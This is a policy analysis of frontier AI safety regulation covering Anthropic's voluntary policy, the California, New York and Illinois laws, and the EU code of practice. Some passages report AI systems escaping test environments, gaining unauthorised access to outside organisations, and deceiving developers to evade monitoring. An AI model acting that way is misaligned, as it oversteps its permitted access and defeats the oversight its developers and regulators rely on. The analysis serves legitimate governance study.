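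Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strategy twelve days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic leads a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and so push competitors to adopt them, and that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that a leading company also speeds up the race to superintelligence, and that this is not worthwhile if its safety practices are still inadequate.

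Amodei's examples are better evidence than the slogan. In October he said that Anthropic had held back Mythos, the model that could find software vulnerabilities, for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). In November he disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the delay, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new advanced models while its safety measures caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

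Anthropic was pausing nine months after it dropped the commitment. This weakens its critics' case that it would never accept a commercial cost. It also weakens the collective action argument, at least for short delays. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic still chose to wait. But nobody outside the company can require it to wait longer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised this objection to an earlier slowdown by Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions".

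The delays may also achieve less than their length suggests. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for research on more capable ones during its first 14 days. Lifland's model suggests that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was harsher, writing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of the offer left him almost speechless.

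### Control without enforcement

Anthropic could change its policy too easily, whereas Haas's account suggests that a rule will become outdated once its authors can no longer reach the people who apply it. The company issued nine versions in under three years. Its staff could correct a badly designed test within months, but they could also remove a threshold as their models approached it. The board must approve changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no regulator or court could hold Anthropic to the 2023 version.

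Anthropic now wants the government to impose limits that the company decided it could not keep to alone. In his November essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He also discusses blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to Anthropic's original policy, except that a public authority would make the decision and apply it to every developer. Lifland supports the power to block models but would rather slow development by capping the compute that companies may use for AI research. Officials can measure compute, but with capability thresholds they would face the same ambiguity that Anthropic faced in its biology tests.

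## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic was free to drop its pause commitment because the policy was voluntary. Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it can fine those that don't. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. All three are much milder than SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

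### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have safeguards in place before it began training a large model, including protection against intruders and the ability to shut the whole system down if the model proved dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators a year after the veto, describes the rest of the bill. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, keep the results and take reasonable precautions.

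The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the official digest on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service. Developers could have used such a model themselves only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether each developer was obeying these rules.

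Owners of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. This duty would have covered domestic customers too, unlike the Commerce Department's cloud proposal. Violations would have carried penalties starting at $50,000, or $100,000 for a repeat offence.

Developers would have faced much larger penalties. If a model killed or injured people, damaged property or put public safety in imminent danger, a developer in breach could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a later offence. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages or asked a court to order the developer to stop. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the bill's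 scope and set standards for the audits.

### The veto and the California report

Newsom objected that small models could be dangerous too, and that SB 1047 ignored where a model was used. A large model doing something trivial would have faced the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He wanted rules based on evidence, and cited the US AI Safety Institute as one of the bodies that would supply it. The Trump administration later redirected the institute.

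Newsom appointed the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to advise him. In a June 2025 report, their group recommended that developers disclose their risks and safety practices, report incidents and submit to independent evaluation. To support disclosure, the group cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI companies likewise know more about their models than anyone else does.

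The report also described a gap in existing whistleblower protections. Whistleblower laws usually protect employees who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. SB 53 largely closed this gap by making such a breach illegal.

### How SB 53 shrank before it passed

Wiener's second bill had three sponsors: the youth-led group Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included two AI safety groups, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as labour unions, parents' groups and Anthropic. So people close to the originators still had allies in Sacramento, and legislators there still listened to them, in the year they lost most of their access in Washington.

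The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and CCIA said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. According to the Assembly committee, he narrowed it "to address opposition concerns" in amendments dated September 5, 2025, six days before the committee's hearing. Compared with an earlier version, the final version drops independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, lowers the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and raises the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It also removes whistleblower protection for contractors, which matters because companies hire outsiders to test their models. The opponents had asked for 60 days in which a company could correct a violation without penalty, but the law does not provide this.

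Some of these changes went against the advice of Newsom's experts. Their report had stressed independent evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small firm can build a very capable model. The trade associations quoted the warning about company size in their letter and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. They complained that the bill covered too few developers. This is an unusual argument for an industry lobby, but a wider law would also have spread its costs over more companies.

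The amendments also narrowed the incidents that a company must report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds. The theft of a frontier model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to a loss of control over a model. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, however, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The legislature wrote in the law's findings that timely reports would help the government respond as dangerous capabilities emerge, but a developer may not have to report stolen weights until someone has been hurt.

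Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would put into law what it and several competitors already did, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also warned that without a law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. Five months later Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, citing competition, and the law did not prevent it from doing so.

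### New York's rewrite and the Illinois law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started closer to SB 1047. A Senate draft, S6953-A, banned releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual outside audits and set penalties of $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations. It also made developers keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests.

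Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they cut the penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

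The rewrite weakened parts of the act but strengthened others. The draft set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the final law covers risks of more than 50. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final law also drops the draft's requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. New York also adopted California's requirements for reports on each new model and confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

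The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. The office can write binding rules and may consider adding to what companies must report or publish. California's emergency office has no comparable power. If New York hires capable staff, the office could update parts of the law without new legislation, although it can't change the compute threshold.

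Illinois followed California and New York on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7, but the Daily Herald reported a signing ceremony on Monday, which was the 6th. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word and adds an annual outside audit.

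| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Developers covered | Some duties above 10^26 FLOP; all duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research exempt | Same tests as California |
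| Documents to publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | As in California, plus any employee who reports a violation in good faith |
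| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the full duties, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. A company that breaks several duties at once might owe more, but no court has yet had to decide how to count violations.

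All three laws also leave an enforcement gap below the revenue threshold. A start-up that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP with investors' money must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the laws' civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. Closing this gap would require new legislation, because each statute sets both the duties and the penalties.

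### The audit clause, removed twice and then enacted

Mandatory outside audits are the clearest case of a provision that failed in California and New York and then passed in Illinois. California's SB 1047 would have required them from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, and the first draft of New York's RAISE Act would have required them as soon as the act took effect. Both bills became law without them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists audits among the provisions in earlier New York drafts that are missing from the final law.

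The New York draft's audit wording reappears in the Illinois law, though. Both give a new large developer 90 days before it must hire an auditor. Both require a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority. Under both, the lead auditor must sign a certification, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that. These shared details suggest that the Illinois drafters worked from the New York text or from a common template. A proposal before the Massachusetts Legislature has nearly the same clause.

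Illinois tightened some conditions. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts on frontier safety. Other changes favour the developer. Under the New York draft, the auditor would have listed every instance of noncompliance it identified, but in Illinois the report covers only "material deviations". A developer may also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but they could make a finding hard to document.

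An Illinois audit is less demanding than one under California's SB 1047 would have been, because it tests compliance with a weaker rule. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to assess whether the company had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas an Illinois auditor checks only whether the company published the required documents and kept the commitments in them. If a company commits to little in its framework, the auditor can truthfully certify full compliance. No state requires the independent verdict on a model's release that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. Still, the Future of Life Institute's panel found that genuinely independent reviews are rare, so an auditor with access to unredacted documents would be a real change.

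The politics in Illinois differed from those in California. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 and that it passed with broad support from both parties. State Representative Daniel Didech, who spoke at the signing, had introduced a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also included third-party audits. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), modelled on SB 53.

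Both companies may have wanted the rule to bind their competitors. They already publish frameworks and pay outsiders to test their models, so an audit would probably raise their costs less than those of a company that does neither. That motive would fit OpenAI's later request that Congress require independent assessment.

Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February. SB 315 offers no such protection in return for publishing and leaves existing rights to sue unchanged.

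### What happens when a company weakens its own framework

California's SB 53 gives some legal force to safety frameworks, which began as voluntary company policies. A large developer must now write, publish, implement and comply with one, and the state attorney general can sue if it fails to comply. Before the law, a company that broke its published safety policy risked only embarrassment. Congress has never imposed a comparable requirement.

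SB 53 leaves nearly all of the framework's content to the company. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its own models internally. But the law doesn't set a threshold or require any particular safeguard. One company might promise never to release a model past a stated biological threshold until outsiders have tested the safeguards. Another might write that it assesses biological risks and applies mitigations where appropriate. Both statements describe an approach, but only the first is specific enough for a prosecutor to easily show that the company violated it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to write vaguely, and METR's comparison had already found vague language in several policies before SB 53 took effect.

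Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release. The model is ready on March 1, a competitor launches on March 3, and the experts need until March 20. If the developer releases its model on March 5 under the existing framework, it breaks its promise and faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

The developer could also change the framework on March 4 to require outside tests only "where practicable", and release the model the next day. SB 53 then gives it 30 days, until April 3, to publish the new text and a justification, so the public might not see the change until four weeks after the release. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so "a competitor had launched" might be enough.

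The developer would still face some constraints. By March 5 it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which should reveal the missing tests. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The law also requires a developer to follow its published framework, so the attorney general could argue that the old framework applied until the new one appeared on the developer's website. No court has ruled on this, and a developer could avoid the argument by publishing the new version first.

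In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its RSP as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be. In February 2026, it removed the pause commitment from the RSP.

Whether SB 53 applied to that change depends on whether the RSP counts as a framework under the law. The law defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the RSP seems to fit this definition. But the law requires a developer to publish only "a" framework, and Anthropic had published a separate one to comply. If only the compliance framework counts, removing the pause commitment from the RSP created no duty under the law, unless Anthropic also made a material change to the compliance framework. If the RSP counts as well, Anthropic had to publish the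 new text and its reasons within 30 days. It published both in any case. California could not have made Anthropic keep the pause commitment under either reading.

The RSP is still partly subject to the law, however. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic wrote in one of its Risk Reports that it had completed a safeguard when it hadn't, the attorney general could sue, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

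A reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that companies would make fewer ambitious commitments in their voluntary policies if each one could lead to a fine. But readers can easily assume that the state enforces the better-known document, when it may enforce only the other one. A company can also put a promise beyond state enforcement by writing it only in the voluntary policy.

### Enforcement so far

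Of the three states' laws, only California's, SB 53, has been in force long enough for a company to have violated it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises and had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

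OpenAI denied the violation. It argued that those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. It also conceded that the framework, which it had written itself, was ambiguously worded, so the dispute was about what OpenAI had promised.

SB 53 provides little guidance for settling such a dispute. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. Courts must interpret the act itself liberally to achieve its purposes, which might favour the stricter reading. The good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, so OpenAI could not simply rely on having sincerely misread its own document. A judge would have to decide what the framework required and then what the model could do.

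The case may never reach a judge. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and California seems to have announced no action against OpenAI or any other developer by early December 2026. The state may have investigated without saying so, since investigations are usually confidential. The first public accusation came from a small nonprofit that compared two of OpenAI's documents, which it could do only because the company had published both, so the publication requirement has worked better so far than the penalty.

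California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed by January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. If the first incident summary is empty, it will be hard to know whether nothing went wrong or whether problems occurred that fell outside the law's definition of a critical incident.

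### Preemption and the federal bills

Federal law could override all of these state laws at once, which is known as preemption. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state laws in court, and it called for proposing to Congress a national framework that would override them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act.

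An executive order can't cancel a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example because it places too heavy a burden on trade between states. By early December 2026, the department had apparently not brought such a case against any of the three frontier laws. The order also didn't stop Illinois from passing the strictest of the three about seven months after Trump signed the order. It may have most affected states that were still deciding whether to legislate, but that is difficult to measure.

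Congress could override the state laws directly. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, a Senate draft in September and further House proposals in November. None appears to have become law by early December, so the state laws still stand.

The effect of preempting the state laws would depend on what Congress replaced them with. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its text of July 22, defines a critical safety incident more broadly than any of the three states. The definition includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under it, the foreign service that copied the weights would have caused a reportable incident on the first day. Replacing the state laws with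 this Act would therefore strengthen the rule on incidents, but safety advocates who defend those laws might lose other protections, such as a state's power to sue.

All three states provide for a federal rule to replace some or all of their own requirements. California's emergency office may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's if it is at least about as strict. A company that chose this route and then broke the federal rule would also violate California law. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its entire act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits about as strict as those in the Illinois act.

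These provisions let federal law replace state requirements without a lawsuit, as long as nothing important gets weaker. Congress isn't bound by that condition and could preempt the state laws while asking only for voluntary commitments. American officials would then lose the power to hold a developer to its own framework. California and Illinois have little ground to object to preemption in principle, since their own laws also stop cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

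## The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act requires more of developers than the laws of California, New York and Illinois do. Article 55 gives a company that offers a model with systemic risk in Europe four extra duties. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many days count as a delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, fills in most of these details.

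Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the four duties. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

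### Originators in the drafting seats

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and Matthias Samwald, an Austrian AI researcher, chaired the group on risk assessment. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Bengio and Anderljung were two of the 21 people who wrote the 2023 design for dangerous-capability evaluations, and they helped draft the code in the months when the originators lost most of their access in Washington.

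The chairs issued drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. Developers, unlike campaign groups, also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text was due in May but came out in July. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it with a parting statement, in which the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

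### What changed after the third draft

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | A separate commitment to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model | Independent tests of the model, required in an appendix |
| Loss of control | One of four risks that every signatory must examine | The same |
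| Other risks, such as those to fundamental rights | A list for "potential consideration" | A required search through five broad types of risk |
| Staff who raise concerns | A separate commitment not to retaliate against them | Non-retaliation listed as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Commitments on safety and security | 16 | 10 |

The changes on outside evaluation and on staff both favoured companies. Under the March draft, outside evaluators would have assessed the risk as a whole, which could include the company's reasoning about how an attack might unfold. The final text only requires them to test the model. Industry groups had objected that the Act doesn't require outside assessment, and Article 55 doesn't mention it. Their lobbying may have caused the change, but the drafters may also have doubted that they had the legal authority to ask for more.

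A company may skip outside testing if its new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it looked early for qualified testers, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organisations can do this testing, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

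The experts kept more provisions than the companies got removed. Outside testing remained the default. After release, signatories must still give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct. Loss of control, the most contested of the four risks, also stayed on the compulsory list. The final text defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication, deception and models that improve other models among the possible causes.

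The requirement to search for other risks owes more to members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. In March, they protested that the third draft made it optional to consider risks to fundamental rights. The final text requires signatories to consider these risks, although they may still conclude that their models pose no systemic risk of that kind.

### From the first notice to the incident report

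Suppose a company tells the Commission on June 1 that a model in training will cross the compute threshold, and plans to release it on September 1. The company must adopt a safety framework by June 29 and then, within five business days, send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework describes tiers of risk and the safeguards that each would require. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

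The company then identifies the risks. It must include four: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. For each risk, it writes scenarios. In one, a criminal gang might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and shut down dozens of hospitals at once.

To judge how realistic a misuse scenario is, testers have to get at least as much out of the model as the attacker could. They receive a version with few or no safeguards, the tools an attacker would have, and enough time, which the code puts at 20 business days or more for most risks and test methods. In a 2024 review of its own policy, Anthropic admitted that it had left out basic elicitation techniques. A signatory that did the same now would fall short of the code's written standard.

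The company next decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. Suppose the next tier is the ability to break into a well-defended network without expert help, and the model succeeds in nine of the ten steps. Even though the model hasn't reached that tier, the company must include a safety margin for abilities the testers missed, later improvements and safeguards that users might get around.

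If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards, such as blocking certain requests or offering the model only to vetted customers, and repeats the assessment. It must also protect the model's weights from threats that include insiders and an outside team of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. But a model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, so more models become exempt as openly released models improve.

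The company must send the AI Office a Model Report by September 1 explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so officials can see what the model did. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter report first and the rest up to 15 business days later. It doesn't have to wait for approval, so it can start selling the model before officials have finished reading the report.

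If something goes wrong after that, the deadline depends on the harm.

| What the model contributed to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

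The reporting period begins when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved in an incident. Under the code, a company must report stolen weights within five days, while California doesn't require a report until someone is hurt.

### A pause commitment in European form

Measure 4.2 of the code is much like the promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until the risks are acceptable. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and changing its own policy did not release it from this measure.

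Unlike Anthropic's later policy, the code also has no clause allowing a signatory to lower its safeguards because a competitor is careless. However, each company decides what "acceptable" means and must justify its definition. A company might argue that withholding its model would achieve little because rivals sell similar ones. The AI Office has not published a decision on any company's criteria, so it is unknown whether it would accept that argument.

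The officials at least have the means to disagree, because they can demand the evidence, test the model themselves and order its withdrawal from the European market.

### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, calls Meta the notable exception among the leading Western developers. The large Chinese developers did not sign either.

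Refusing to sign does not remove the four duties, so Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Signing has some advantages, because the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code and must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing should have meant a large change for xAI, with its loosely worded policy, because the chapter requires measurable tiers and a documented decision. Yet a year later the Future of Life Institute's panel still found no link between the company's danger thresholds and its releases.

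### Maintenance after the chairs left

The chairs' mandate ended with publication, and their parting statement mostly lists what the Commission still had to do. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover far more models than the most advanced ones, with estimates in the hundreds within a few years. Dozens of companies with much weaker models could then have to follow a procedure suited to OpenAI, and the same few officials would have to read all their reports.

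The chairs also wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and organising revisions. The office does not seem to have issued a revised chapter by early December 2026, though a two-year cycle would run until July 2027. The threshold has not changed either.

The chairs endorsed a call for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the whole Act. They also urged the Commission to recruit as the British institute does, with head-hunters, higher pay and faster hiring. Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that fewer than 50 people were working on AI safety in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

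Two of their other requests fared better. They asked for a safe channel for employees to report violations, and the AI Office opened one in November 2025. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, to support testing. This partly addresses their worry that nobody in the office had time to follow frontier developments.

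Some of the drafters have returned as advisers. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts with renewable two-year terms, among them Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, are also members. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluating models. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, and on AI systems that improve themselves. The originators therefore still have access, but they can't amend the code, and officials can ignore their advice.

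The European Commission now interprets the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published in October, covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The study examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other dangerous industries, and turns the result into a checklist. The code says, for example, that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. Guidance like this study can keep a text usable without reopening negotiations, although only the EU's courts can settle what the Act itself requires.

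### Standards and the simplification package

The code was partly meant to be temporary. Under Article 55, companies may rely on it until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, a technical document that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the law. Companies could then follow the standard instead, and the people who wrote it would have more influence than the code's drafters. So far the standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, and have fallen behind schedule on those. They seem to have published no harmonised standard for models with systemic risk, so the code remains the main route to compliance.

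The EU's simplification package of July 2026 also did not change the four duties. It mostly postponed the rules for high-risk uses, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that the package also extends the relief for small businesses to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. This could have a minor effect on the code, which already lets such companies shorten their Model Reports. A well-funded laboratory with 200 researchers and almost no sales could qualify while training a model as dangerous as OpenAI's, much as it could avoid the full duties in California.

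### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

Until its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic came under pressure to do the same with Mythos. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it received access if needed.

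On August 2 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines followed on August 10. The European Commission said it would prefer to start with technical talks with companies and keep its formal powers in reserve.

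The Commission used its powers within weeks. It sent the first requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). They also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor models after release. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

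In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That summer an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In October *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

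The inquiry may depend on whether the Act covers these accidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. The code is written for a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. Andrš (2026), however, argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models never released to the public may fall under the Act. If the exemption is as broad as the companies' defenders claim, the AI Office can do little about an agent that escapes before launch, which is one of the main dangers the loss-of-control provisions are meant to address.

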